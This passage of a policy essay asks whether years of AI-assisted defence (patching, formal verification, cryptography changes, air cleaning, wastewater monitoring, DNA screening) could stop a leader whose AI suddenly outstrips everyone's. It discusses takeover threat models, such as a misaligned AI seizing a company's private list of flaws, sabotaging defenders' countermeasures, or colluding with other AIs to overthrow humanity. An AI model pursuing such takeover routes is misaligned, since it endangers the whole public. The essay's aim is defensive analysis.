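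Better language models could also speed up the discovery of a new kind of AI. A company with strong private models would then be more likely to make the discovery than an obscure team with a few graphics cards, so rivals and governments would at least know whom to watch. But Byrnes points out that it hardly matters who makes the discovery if the result is equally sudden. The point about competence also doesn't depend on brains. If language models drive the whole acceleration, the steps may be smaller, but the leader's AI would still end up far more capable than the AI that built the defences.

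### Why terrorists are easier to prepare for than a late leader

People can prepare for more capable attackers when someone else reaches the dangerous capability before the attackers do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, described this in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which argues against trying to permanently keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. She distinguishes two targets for policy. A *frontier target* concerns the most advanced AI at any given time, which keeps getting more expensive to train. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a beginner attack the US power grid. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive at first, but it soon becomes cheap.

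Toner compares this with a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch the few large stocks. Eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

Toner instead recommends using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, society knows roughly what terrorists and criminals will soon be able to do. It can train power grid operators, build the best models into defensive software, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. Delaying a model's open release extends this time, and forecasting lets preparation begin before a dangerous capability appears.

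AI costs fall so fast that most buffers are short. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

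Costs fall fastest right after a level of performance first appears, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would still make last year's abilities cheap. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either, since the best open models that run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

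Falling prices help defenders finish work that AI can already do. Suppose a thorough security review of a program costs $100,000 when AI first becomes able to do it. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the review would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two, so small organisations could afford it too. The real saving would probably be smaller. One reader of the Epoch study pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. An attacker can often skip the approval, since a failed attempt may do them little harm.

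Cheap AI could also give defenders an enormous number of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. These agents could check a huge amount of code or equipment for known kinds of weakness, but they would help less against an attack that none of them could understand.

The buffer fails against a late leader, because the leader has the most advanced AI. Defenders can look at today's best models to see what terrorists may be able to do next year, but they have no model ahead of the leader's from which to predict what the leader will be able to do. Some hope that defenders could always use a newer model against an attacker's older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but a late leader would have a newer model than the defenders.

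Toner explicitly leaves frontier targets and AI takeover out of the argument. People have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough even against terrorists if AI advanced very fast and several new dangers arrived within a few years. Some measures taken during a buffer could still obstruct a late leader, but which ones would do so depends on why they work.

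### Removing an opportunity or outmatching an attacker

Some protections remove an opportunity for every attacker. Once a programmer deletes faulty code, even a superintelligence cannot exploit it. Other protections work only against some attackers. A detector trained on known attacks works until somebody invents one it does not recognise. Most real measures do some of both, but five examples show the difference.

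| Protection | What it does | What a much stronger attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software flaw | Removes that flaw for everyone | Find a different flaw that weaker AI missed |
| Training a detector on known attacks | Outmatches attackers who use familiar methods | Devise an unfamiliar method |
| Renting idle chips, which raises their price | Outmatches attackers with less money | Earn more from each chip and outbid the present users |
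| Teaching people to recognise manipulation | Outmatches less skilful manipulators | Persuade them in ways they don't notice |
| Giving essential workers good masks | Removes most chances to infect a wearer through the air, whoever designed the germ | Infect people by another route, or before they put the masks on |

The measures in the first and last rows both remove something, but they differ in what the defender needs to know. Someone must find a flaw before it can be repaired, so repairing flaws one at a time fixes only those the defender is able to find. Byrnes's reply applies fully to this approach. If weaker AI finds and fixes 1,000 flaws in a program that has 1,010, the program is much safer against weaker attackers, but a stronger attacker can still get in through the remaining ten.

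Some protections block a whole class of attacks at once. A good mask filters particles of a certain size, whatever germ they carry. A mathematical proof that a program can never make a certain kind of error rules out every attack that relies on that error, including those nobody has thought of. Because weaker AI can help build such protections without foreseeing what a superintelligence would try, they are the best answer to Byrnes that the gradual phase could produce.

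Defences that block a whole class of attack still leave the attacker free to use attacks outside that class. A proof that a program is secure doesn't prevent an attacker from getting the password from an employee, and masks that protect people from a pathogen don't protect crops from disease. Defenders would have to block enough classes that no remaining route, or combination of routes, was likely to give the leader control. They might overlook a class because recognising that it exists can take competence they don't have.

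Outmatching can still help while the defender keeps up. A detector retrained every month on the best available AI may catch a leader who is only slightly ahead, or force that leader to move more slowly to stay hidden. But outmatching becomes less useful as the capability gap grows, and the gap can become very large during a late acceleration. Removal does not lose its value as the gap grows, but it needs upkeep because new software brings new flaws, masks deteriorate in storage, and organisations drop precautions that seem pointless in a quiet year.

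## Would years of AI-assisted repair make computer systems hard to break into?

People have used AI to harden software on a larger scale than anything else, and the record from 2026 gives some idea of how far repair can go. If a late leader could break into most of the world's computers, it would gain money, chips to run more copies of its AI, and access to power grids, factories and weapons. Otherwise, it would have to use slower and more visible methods.

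### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Several people have to act before it stops being dangerous. Someone finds the flaw, and someone checks that it is real and that an attacker could reach it. The finder reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after the code, who in open-source projects may be a few volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a correction, or *patch*. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the new version.

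So far AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Checking is slower, and by early October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in important software.

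AI also writes patches quickly, but it is less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six serious and complex flaws. A patch passed only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few passed, often because the models repaired only some of the affected code or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary flaws, and stronger models have come out since. Still, maintainers have good reason to want a skilled person to review each patch.

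Installation is the step of repair that depends least on intelligence. An organisation has to know that it runs the faulty program, find a time to stop it, and make sure the update breaks nothing else. Caution is reasonable, since a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. But waiting is also dangerous, because attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw it fixes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that extra speed may help defenders more than attackers at this stage, because attackers already move fast and defenders have more room to improve, especially in getting protections installed widely.

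### Buterin's case that defenders win in the end

Many security professionals think that the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly and deter attackers by keeping a stock of flaws to use against them. Vitalik Buterin disagrees, and argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defenders.

Buterin accepts that a superintelligent AI would find many software flaws if only the attacker had it. But if comparable tools are openly available, developers will run them on every new version of a program before releasing it. The developer's AI will already have found whatever the attacker's AI could. The faulty version never reaches the public, so nobody has to hurry to install a patch.

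Two trends support the view that years of repair could make systems hard to break into. Carefully written code seems to contain fewer flaws per thousand lines than it used to, though Buterin's figures come from a survey that an AI compiled. Developers also increasingly isolate the parts of a system from one another, so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to the rest.

Buterin expects flaws to survive in code that doesn't do what its developer wanted, because human intentions are hard to state, and in software where security matters little and people would rather have more features. He argues that neither kind of flaw would give an attacker full control of a system that keeps people alive. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write code without flaws that serious, Buterin says, superintelligence would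 be far weaker than the scenario assumes.

That last argument holds only if some of the copies work for the defenders, and after a late acceleration the leader would have the best ones. The leader's private model may find flaws that the public model the developer used had missed, so Buterin's endgame holds only if the program has no usable flaws left by then. A small program that does one job might reach that point, but a large one that gains new features every month probably would not, and AI makes large programs easy to write.

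### Why attackers can win with weaker tools

Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that attack has the advantage in cybersecurity and nine that defence does, then considered how AI would change each. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for one answer.

The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one success. Lohn gives an example in which a superior defensive AI finds and closes a million likely ways in, while an inferior attacking AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker can use it. Suppose defenders have closed 99.9% of all the ways in, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of all the ways in. The chance that at least one of the thousand still works is about 63%. If defenders have closed 99.99%, the chance is still about 10%.

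The flaws an AI finds may not be a random sample. Lohn also considers the possibility that the better AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more, so the weaker attacker never gets in. Neither case is very reassuring about a late leader, which would be the attacker and also have the better AI, so defenders would need the flaws to run out.

Defenders have advantages of their own. They decide how to lay out their networks, which programs to run and what to keep off the internet. They can monitor everything on their machines, and they can place several barriers in a row so that one mistake exposes the intruder. They can also run large AI models on site, whereas an intruder has to either bring in a small one or risk discovery by sending data out.

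Some of these advantages shrink when the attacker is a late leader. It could use its own computers to search open-source code for flaws without anyone noticing. Fear of retaliation restrains states and criminals, but it may not restrain a leader that expects to win outright.

The leader would also have a harder task than most attackers, who can choose weak targets, such as the worst-protected hospital out of thousands. Decisive action would probably require success against many particular targets, including the best defended, within a short time. If the leader had to disable twenty independent systems and had a 90% chance with each, it would succeed against all twenty only about 12% of the time. If all twenty ran the same software, a single flaw might open them all, and the chance would be close to 90% again. The protection that hardening gives therefore depends on how varied the world's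 important systems are, as well as on how many flaws each contains.

Defenders can also limit the damage from a successful break-in with offline backups, paper ballots and manual controls, which help however skilled the intruder is. Lohn points out that AI could weaken this protection as well as improve it. If driverless cars have no steering wheels, or operators forget how to run a plant by hand, people can't take over when the computers fail.

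### What happened when AI searched the world's software

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos, a model it had kept from general release because it was skilled at attacking software. In an early result reported by devtake, Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

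These firms employ engineers and control their own code, so they can repair the flaws the AI finds. Open-source projects, whose code many of these firms rely on, have had more trouble doing so. Anthropic's (2026) figures from its own searches of open-source software show where backlogs form.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
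| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review. Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws, and fewer than one in fifty of the items on the original list.

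Critics put the number lower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also counted 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic withholds the details of each finding until a disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference between 217 and 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar mismatch in September, 202 against 421, and suspected that nobody was checking the records properly.

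Both counts leave out many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. So 629 is a fair indication of how quickly open-source maintainers can handle reports, but a poor measure of everything Mythos has done for security.

That speed has hardly changed. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. Since then, maintainers have patched about 100 flaws a month, both before and after September, while Anthropic has reported about 650 a month. The number reported but not patched has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Even if Anthropic stopped reporting today, clearing that backlog at the same pace would take nearly four years. The comparison is rough because Anthropic lowered some totals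 in November after finding duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

Some of the backlog matters less than its size suggests, because leaving a harmless bug unfixed does not help a late leader break in. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Among flaws that both Anthropic's Claude models and maintainers had rated by September, the models rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

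VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. It treats this as a failure, because flaws that wait unreported give others time to find them first. Anthropic says that many were duplicates of its own earlier findings. Whatever the cause, when searches keep finding the same flaws, it may also mean that the flaws this kind of AI can find are running low. A repair is then more likely to remove one that an attacker would have found. A more capable AI could still find flaws that none of these searches came near.

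A backlog is also dangerous because anyone who finds flaws faster than others can fix them has a private list of possible ways to break in. Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers will repair them, but it is also one of the companies that could become the late leader. A misaligned AI inside such a company might get hold of the list.

The pattern is similar across all software. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November article in Clubic, reported that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by the middle of that month. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. That share has held steady, but the total has doubled, so attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before.

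Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The repairs may have come in time, or the flaws may not have been worth using. Either way, this is weak evidence about what a late leader could do. Criminals need only a few reliable methods and stop looking once they have them, whereas a leader trying to take control of many systems at once could use thousands.

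A rich company can use AI to repair many flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A few years at that rate could remove a large share of the flaws that present AI can find in Microsoft's products, but every customer would have far more updates to test and install.

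Later that month, on 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

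The PHP case went fairly well for defenders. The people who found the flaws reported them, and large sites protected themselves in the meantime while the developers fixed them. But the flaws were already in software that much of the internet depends on, and defenders learned of them because the finders chose to report them, which a late leader would have no reason to do.

Defenders' access to good tools, Buterin's main condition, has improved during the year but remains incomplete. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and another programme into one with three levels of access, which let in more defenders. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts welcomed the faster discovery of bugs but still saw repair as the bottleneck. So for now, many defenders would gain more from help with repairs than from better tools for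 finding bugs.

### The machines that nobody updates

Anthropic's figure of 629 only covers repairs up to the release of a patch, and the company notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. Late installation can cause enormous damage. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and NotPetya used the same flaw in June.

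Even a small fraction of machines left unpatched can be a large number. If a million computers run a faulty program and half of those still unpatched install the fix each month, about 15,600 remain unpatched after six months. If half install it each year instead, about 700,000 do.

Whether this helps a late leader depends on what it needs. An AI could use any neglected machine to steal computing power or hide copies of itself, and there will probably be plenty as long as people own old computers. To disable a rival's air defences, it would have to break into particular machines whose owners may patch them within days. Years of AI-assisted repair would make the second task harder much sooner than the first.

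Some equipment can't be patched. Hardware flaws are difficult to correct after manufacture, and a factory controller may stay in service for decades. The US National Security Agency warned in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The owner of such equipment can only replace or disconnect it, and AI can do little to speed that up until it makes manufacturing and installation cheaper.

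### Proving that a flaw is absent

*Formal verification* tries to show that a program has no flaws of particular kinds, which searching for flaws one at a time can never do. An engineer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. A person or an AI then builds a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a small, well-studied program checks the proof line by line.

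A proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. If the specification requires that the function never read outside its assigned memory, and the proof is sound, no input will make it do so.

The method used to take too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, a *kernel* (the central part of an operating system), took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching flaws (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

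This is an unusually good use of AI from the gradual phase because the checker rejects faulty proofs, so the defender doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote them. A moderately capable AI can therefore produce protection that holds against a much more capable one, which patching and monitoring can't guarantee. It also avoids a problem with AI-written patches, which can pass tests while leaving the real mistake in place. Lohn similarly argues that if AI raises the share of systems that are provably secure, even superhuman attackers will have fewer ways in.

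But a proof covers only what its specification covers. One of the results from October shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that run several tasks at once, larger inputs, or any other kind of mistake. Anthropic's ledger includes a critical flaw that let people skip a chat program's login and get administrator rights. A proof of memory safety would not have ruled out that flaw, because a program can handle its memory correctly and still let the wrong person in.

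The specification may also be wrong. Suppose a bank proves that its program pays out only when a manager's account approves. If an attacker takes over that account, the program can still pay out the money, even though the proof is valid. Buterin's first category of surviving flaws consists of errors like this. AI can help by suggesting cases that the engineers forgot, but somebody has to decide what the system is for, and a stronger attacker may notice an omission that the defenders missed.

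A proof about a program normally assumes that the chip running it behaves as its manual describes. A hidden defect or a deliberate change during manufacture would break that assumption. Buterin accepts that hardware will need much higher standards, and favours production lines designed around verification from the start. He cites IRIS, a project on checking hardware, as an early effort. Building and replacing hardware takes much longer than proving things about code, so hardware security would probably lag behind software security.

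The proof does not cover people, so an attacker can still bribe or deceive an employee who has legitimate access. But verification forces the attacker towards such methods, and a leader that has to recruit insiders at dozens of organisations is more likely to be discovered than one that can open all their systems with one piece of code.

The strong conclusion, that decisive action would not be likely to succeed, requires defenders to have verified software and trustworthy hardware in most of the systems that a leader would have to control. The 123 libraries fall far short of that. The weaker conclusion requires much less. Verifying the kernels, login systems and network gateways in front of the most important machines would remove many of the quickest routes in, and that might be affordable within a few years if the cost of proofs keeps falling.

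### When the mathematics underneath was weaker than people thought

Even a verified program often depends on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. Encryption keeps a message secret because reading it without the key would require solving a problem that appears to be too hard. The evidence that the problem is hard is usually that many skilled people have tried to solve it and failed. If it turns out to be easier than they thought, an attacker could read the message even if the program has been proved to encrypt correctly.

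Something like this happened in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for codes and codebreaking, and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found that some cryptography used on the internet rests on weaker mathematics than people had assumed. The weaknesses had been there from the start, but nobody had reported them before. The companies reported them to the US government and have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

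These discoveries are separate from the research on *lattice cryptography* that Anthropic published on 30 November. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that many people confused the two. Lattice methods are part of *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. One of the four published papers describes a new attack on some lattice problems, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards because the standards rely on different mathematics.

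The discoveries support Byrnes's view that a more capable AI will find opportunities that everyone before it missed. Experts had been examining the cryptography in public, with strong professional reasons to find a weakness and access to AI of the gradual phase, but they had still missed one. A late leader with a private model could find similar weaknesses and keep them secret.

However, two companies made such discoveries, so neither had the knowledge to itself. A leader can't count on a secret advantage for long if its closest competitor is likely to find the same weakness soon afterwards. It is unclear how long the advantage would last, because the companies are withholding the exact dates. The two companies are also at about the same level, so the case gives no evidence that a follower six months behind, or a public body using released models, would have found the weaknesses in time.

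Both companies warned the government, which gave defenders time to adapt. They restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In a joint statement, they argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. But defenders get this time only if whoever finds the weakness wants it repaired. A leader preparing to take control would have kept the same discovery secret, and no repairs would have started.

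Secrecy also hurt defenders. Soghoian complained that NIST had given almost no technical information, and that the experts who knew more had, as he understood it, promised to keep quiet. Most organisations therefore had to act without knowing which of their systems were at risk, though they did know what to move to. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), and the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

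Replacing the cryptography will not protect messages that somebody has already copied. DiMolfetta reports an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, presumably to read them later. A leader that broke an old encryption method could search years of stored traffic for plans, material for blackmail, and passwords that organisations haven't since changed.

The replacement encryption may not stay secure forever. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which reviewed Anthropic's lattice research, found that the new attack doesn't break the US standards. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the switch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. Engineers can build systems that let operators swap algorithms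 without redesigning everything else. Doing this during the gradual phase would harden systems without anyone having to guess which algorithm will fail.

Even a quick switch takes months. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and have some of the best AI in the world, yet they had planned to switch their own systems several years from now. They have since sped up and expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. If capability were doubling every month by then, a leader could become many times more capable before a well-informed defender finished replacing one broken method.

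## Could physical and biological defences be built in time?

Air filters and disease sensors take even longer to install than new encryption, because people have to manufacture them and fit them building by building. They matter most against biological attack, which is how the AI in *AI 2027* kills almost everyone. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) compared attack and defence in several fields and judged that attackers currently have their clearest advantage in biology, though they call these ratings speculative.

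### Three layers of protection, multiplied

A disease's *reproduction number* is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1, and shrinks and eventually ends when it is below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of around 15 in a population without immunity.

Vitalik Buterin proposes three kinds of defence. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light would remove or destroy germs in indoor air, which might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that run in the background and tell people within hours that they are infected would let them isolate early, for a threefold cut. Even a crude way of strengthening immunity in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Each layer acts on the transmission that the others leave, so the reductions multiply:

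4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, and 15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.8.

At a reproduction number of 0.8, even measles would die out in a population that had never been exposed to it. No single layer could achieve this, since cleaner air alone would leave the number at almost 4. Even with all the layers in place, if cleaner air cut transmission threefold instead of fourfold, the number would be 1.1 and the disease would keep spreading slowly. The factors are rough guesses, though Buterin thinks technology could eventually do much better.

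They also assume that nearly everyone uses the defences. Suppose cleaner air reaches only two-thirds of the places where people infect one another. Transmission in those places falls to a quarter of its earlier level but stays the same in the other third, so the total falls only by half. The table repeats the calculation for the other layers, assuming the gaps in each layer are random.

| Layer | Reduction with full use | Share of transmission it reaches | Actual reduction |
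|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | 4 | two-thirds | 2 |
| Rapid detection | 3 | half | 1.5 |
| Stronger immunity | 1.5 | half | 1.2 |
| All three together | 18 | | 3.6 |

The reproduction number is then still about 4. If 1,000 people are infected at the start, the fifth round of infections would add about 400 new cases with full use of the defences and about 1.3 million with partial use. If some cities adopted all the defences and others adopted none, the disease could die out in the first group and keep spreading in the second.

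Full use would not save everyone either. At a reproduction number of 0.8, each person infected in the original attack leads to about six cases in all, so a large attack could still cause a terrible epidemic. Buterin claims that the attacker would not get a "clean victory", in which almost everybody dies before anyone can respond. He adds that if people continuously read the genetic material in the environment in enough places, a disease could hardly spread around the world unnoticed. He leaves "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules) and mosquito-sized killer drones out of the calculation, but he doubts that either would bring a sudden, complete victory.

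### What existed by late 2026

Cleaner air is the largest factor in Buterin's calculation, and outside hospitals it depends mostly on voluntary action. US hospital standards call for the equivalent of about 8 to 12 air changes an hour. In 2023 ASHRAE, the main American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in ordinary buildings, but it isn't binding until a government or building owner adopts it.

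The newest tool is *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light that inactivates germs but barely penetrates human skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Gavriel, in *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?*, calls it extremely promising and tries to explain why so few places have it. One obstacle is installation. According to Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), engineers have to match the lamps to a room's layout and airflow, and older hospitals may need custom designs and a large upfront payment. The light can also form irritating compounds in indoor air. AI could quickly plan the layout of a million rooms, but electricians would still have to install the lamps in each one.

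Disease monitoring has spread further. Sewage contains genetic material from infected people, including those who feel well and never see a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a national network that tests it. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network grew from 295 sites covering about 12% of the population in 2020 to 1,871 covering about 45% in 2024. Other countries have similar programmes, such as the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026), which tests at selected sites around the country.

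The network can detect a new variant before doctors do. When a new coronavirus variant reached the United States in late 2025, scientists had found it in sewage in about 20 states by the time anyone identified it in a patient, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). A programme that tests international travellers also helped trace the variant.

Buterin's threefold cut would require much more than this. That reduction depends on individuals learning that they are infected, whereas sewage tests give officials data about a whole community. The results are also slow. In 2024, a typical sample took seven days to go from collection to the CDC's database, half as long as in 2022. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about fivefold in that time.

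Most of the tests also look only for known germs. In November 2026 the CDC was sharing sewage data on six viruses, including influenza, measles and the virus that causes COVID-19. Buterin points out that the usual test, PCR, copies genetic sequences the laboratory chose in advance, so it can't reveal unfamiliar ones. Reading all the sequences in a sample could reveal them, but Mark-Carew and colleagues still list sequencing beyond the coronavirus as future work.

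American coverage seems to have shrunk since 2024. In June 2026 The Sick Times counted about 1,300 sites serving 144 million people. Part of the drop may come from a difference in counting methods, because the CDC's yearly totals include sites that reported for only part of the year.

Funding is a clearer problem. The CDC had awarded more than $500 million to health departments, but the money came from temporary emergency funds. In February, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that a new spending law had apparently averted a crisis for that year. In April, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the agency would have nothing for the national programme after 30 September. Several states had enough to continue into 2027 or beyond. Ladyzhets's *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* (2026) reported that, as the deadline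 approached, the CDC announced a "brief gap" in data from about 200 sites while it awarded a new contract. The society had asked Congress for at least $120 million a year, less than a dollar for each person the network covers.

Screening synthetic DNA works earlier, by making it harder to obtain the genetic material of a dangerous germ. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people who receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from suppliers whose screening tools have passed government tests. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that an approved tool has not authorised. Offenders can lose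 federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded buyers, but two bills in Congress would cover the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even complete screening would protect better against terrorists than against a late leader that could use a government's laboratories.

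Stronger general immunity is the least developed of Buterin's layers of defence. He has in mind something safer, broader and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines, and nothing like it is in general use.

Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences beforehand, and said that even Covid had not led to massive investment in them. The American record only partly supports him. Covid led to a monitoring network that grew sixfold in four years, but its budget was in doubt as soon as the emergency money ran out.

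### Kokotajlo and Davidson on six months

In a July 2025 response to Buterin, Kokotajlo conceded that careful preparation could foil any particular method of taking over by force, including biological weapons. He also conceded that a rival company whose superintelligent AI was on humanity's side could put countermeasures in place quickly enough.

But Kokotajlo expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. Even if one did, he thought a six-month lead was "probably too big". The stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders had missed, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the acceleration. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, which he thought unlikely because making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company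 back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI progress could accelerate, replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because rolling out broad physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take several years. He saw this as a reason to be happier about a world where only one laboratory learns to make AI trustworthy, and as a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, warned that several superintelligent AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains if none of them was trustworthy.

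Davidson's reply depends on how long building takes compared with the lead. Suppose an army of robots takes three years to build, and a defender starts building its own six months after the leader. When the leader finishes, the defender has done 30 of its 36 months of work and may be strong enough to resist. If advanced AI cuts the building time to four months, the leader finishes two months before the defender starts.

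Kokotajlo expects industry to accelerate in this way. For France to survive, its power grid would have to withstand superintelligent hackers, and its forces would have to beat a huge army of robots and drones from factories in both the United States and China. Davidson's argument depends on the physical delay staying well above six months, but its length remains a guess because nobody has yet seen how fast a superintelligent AI could build factories.

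### Which routes to control need factories?

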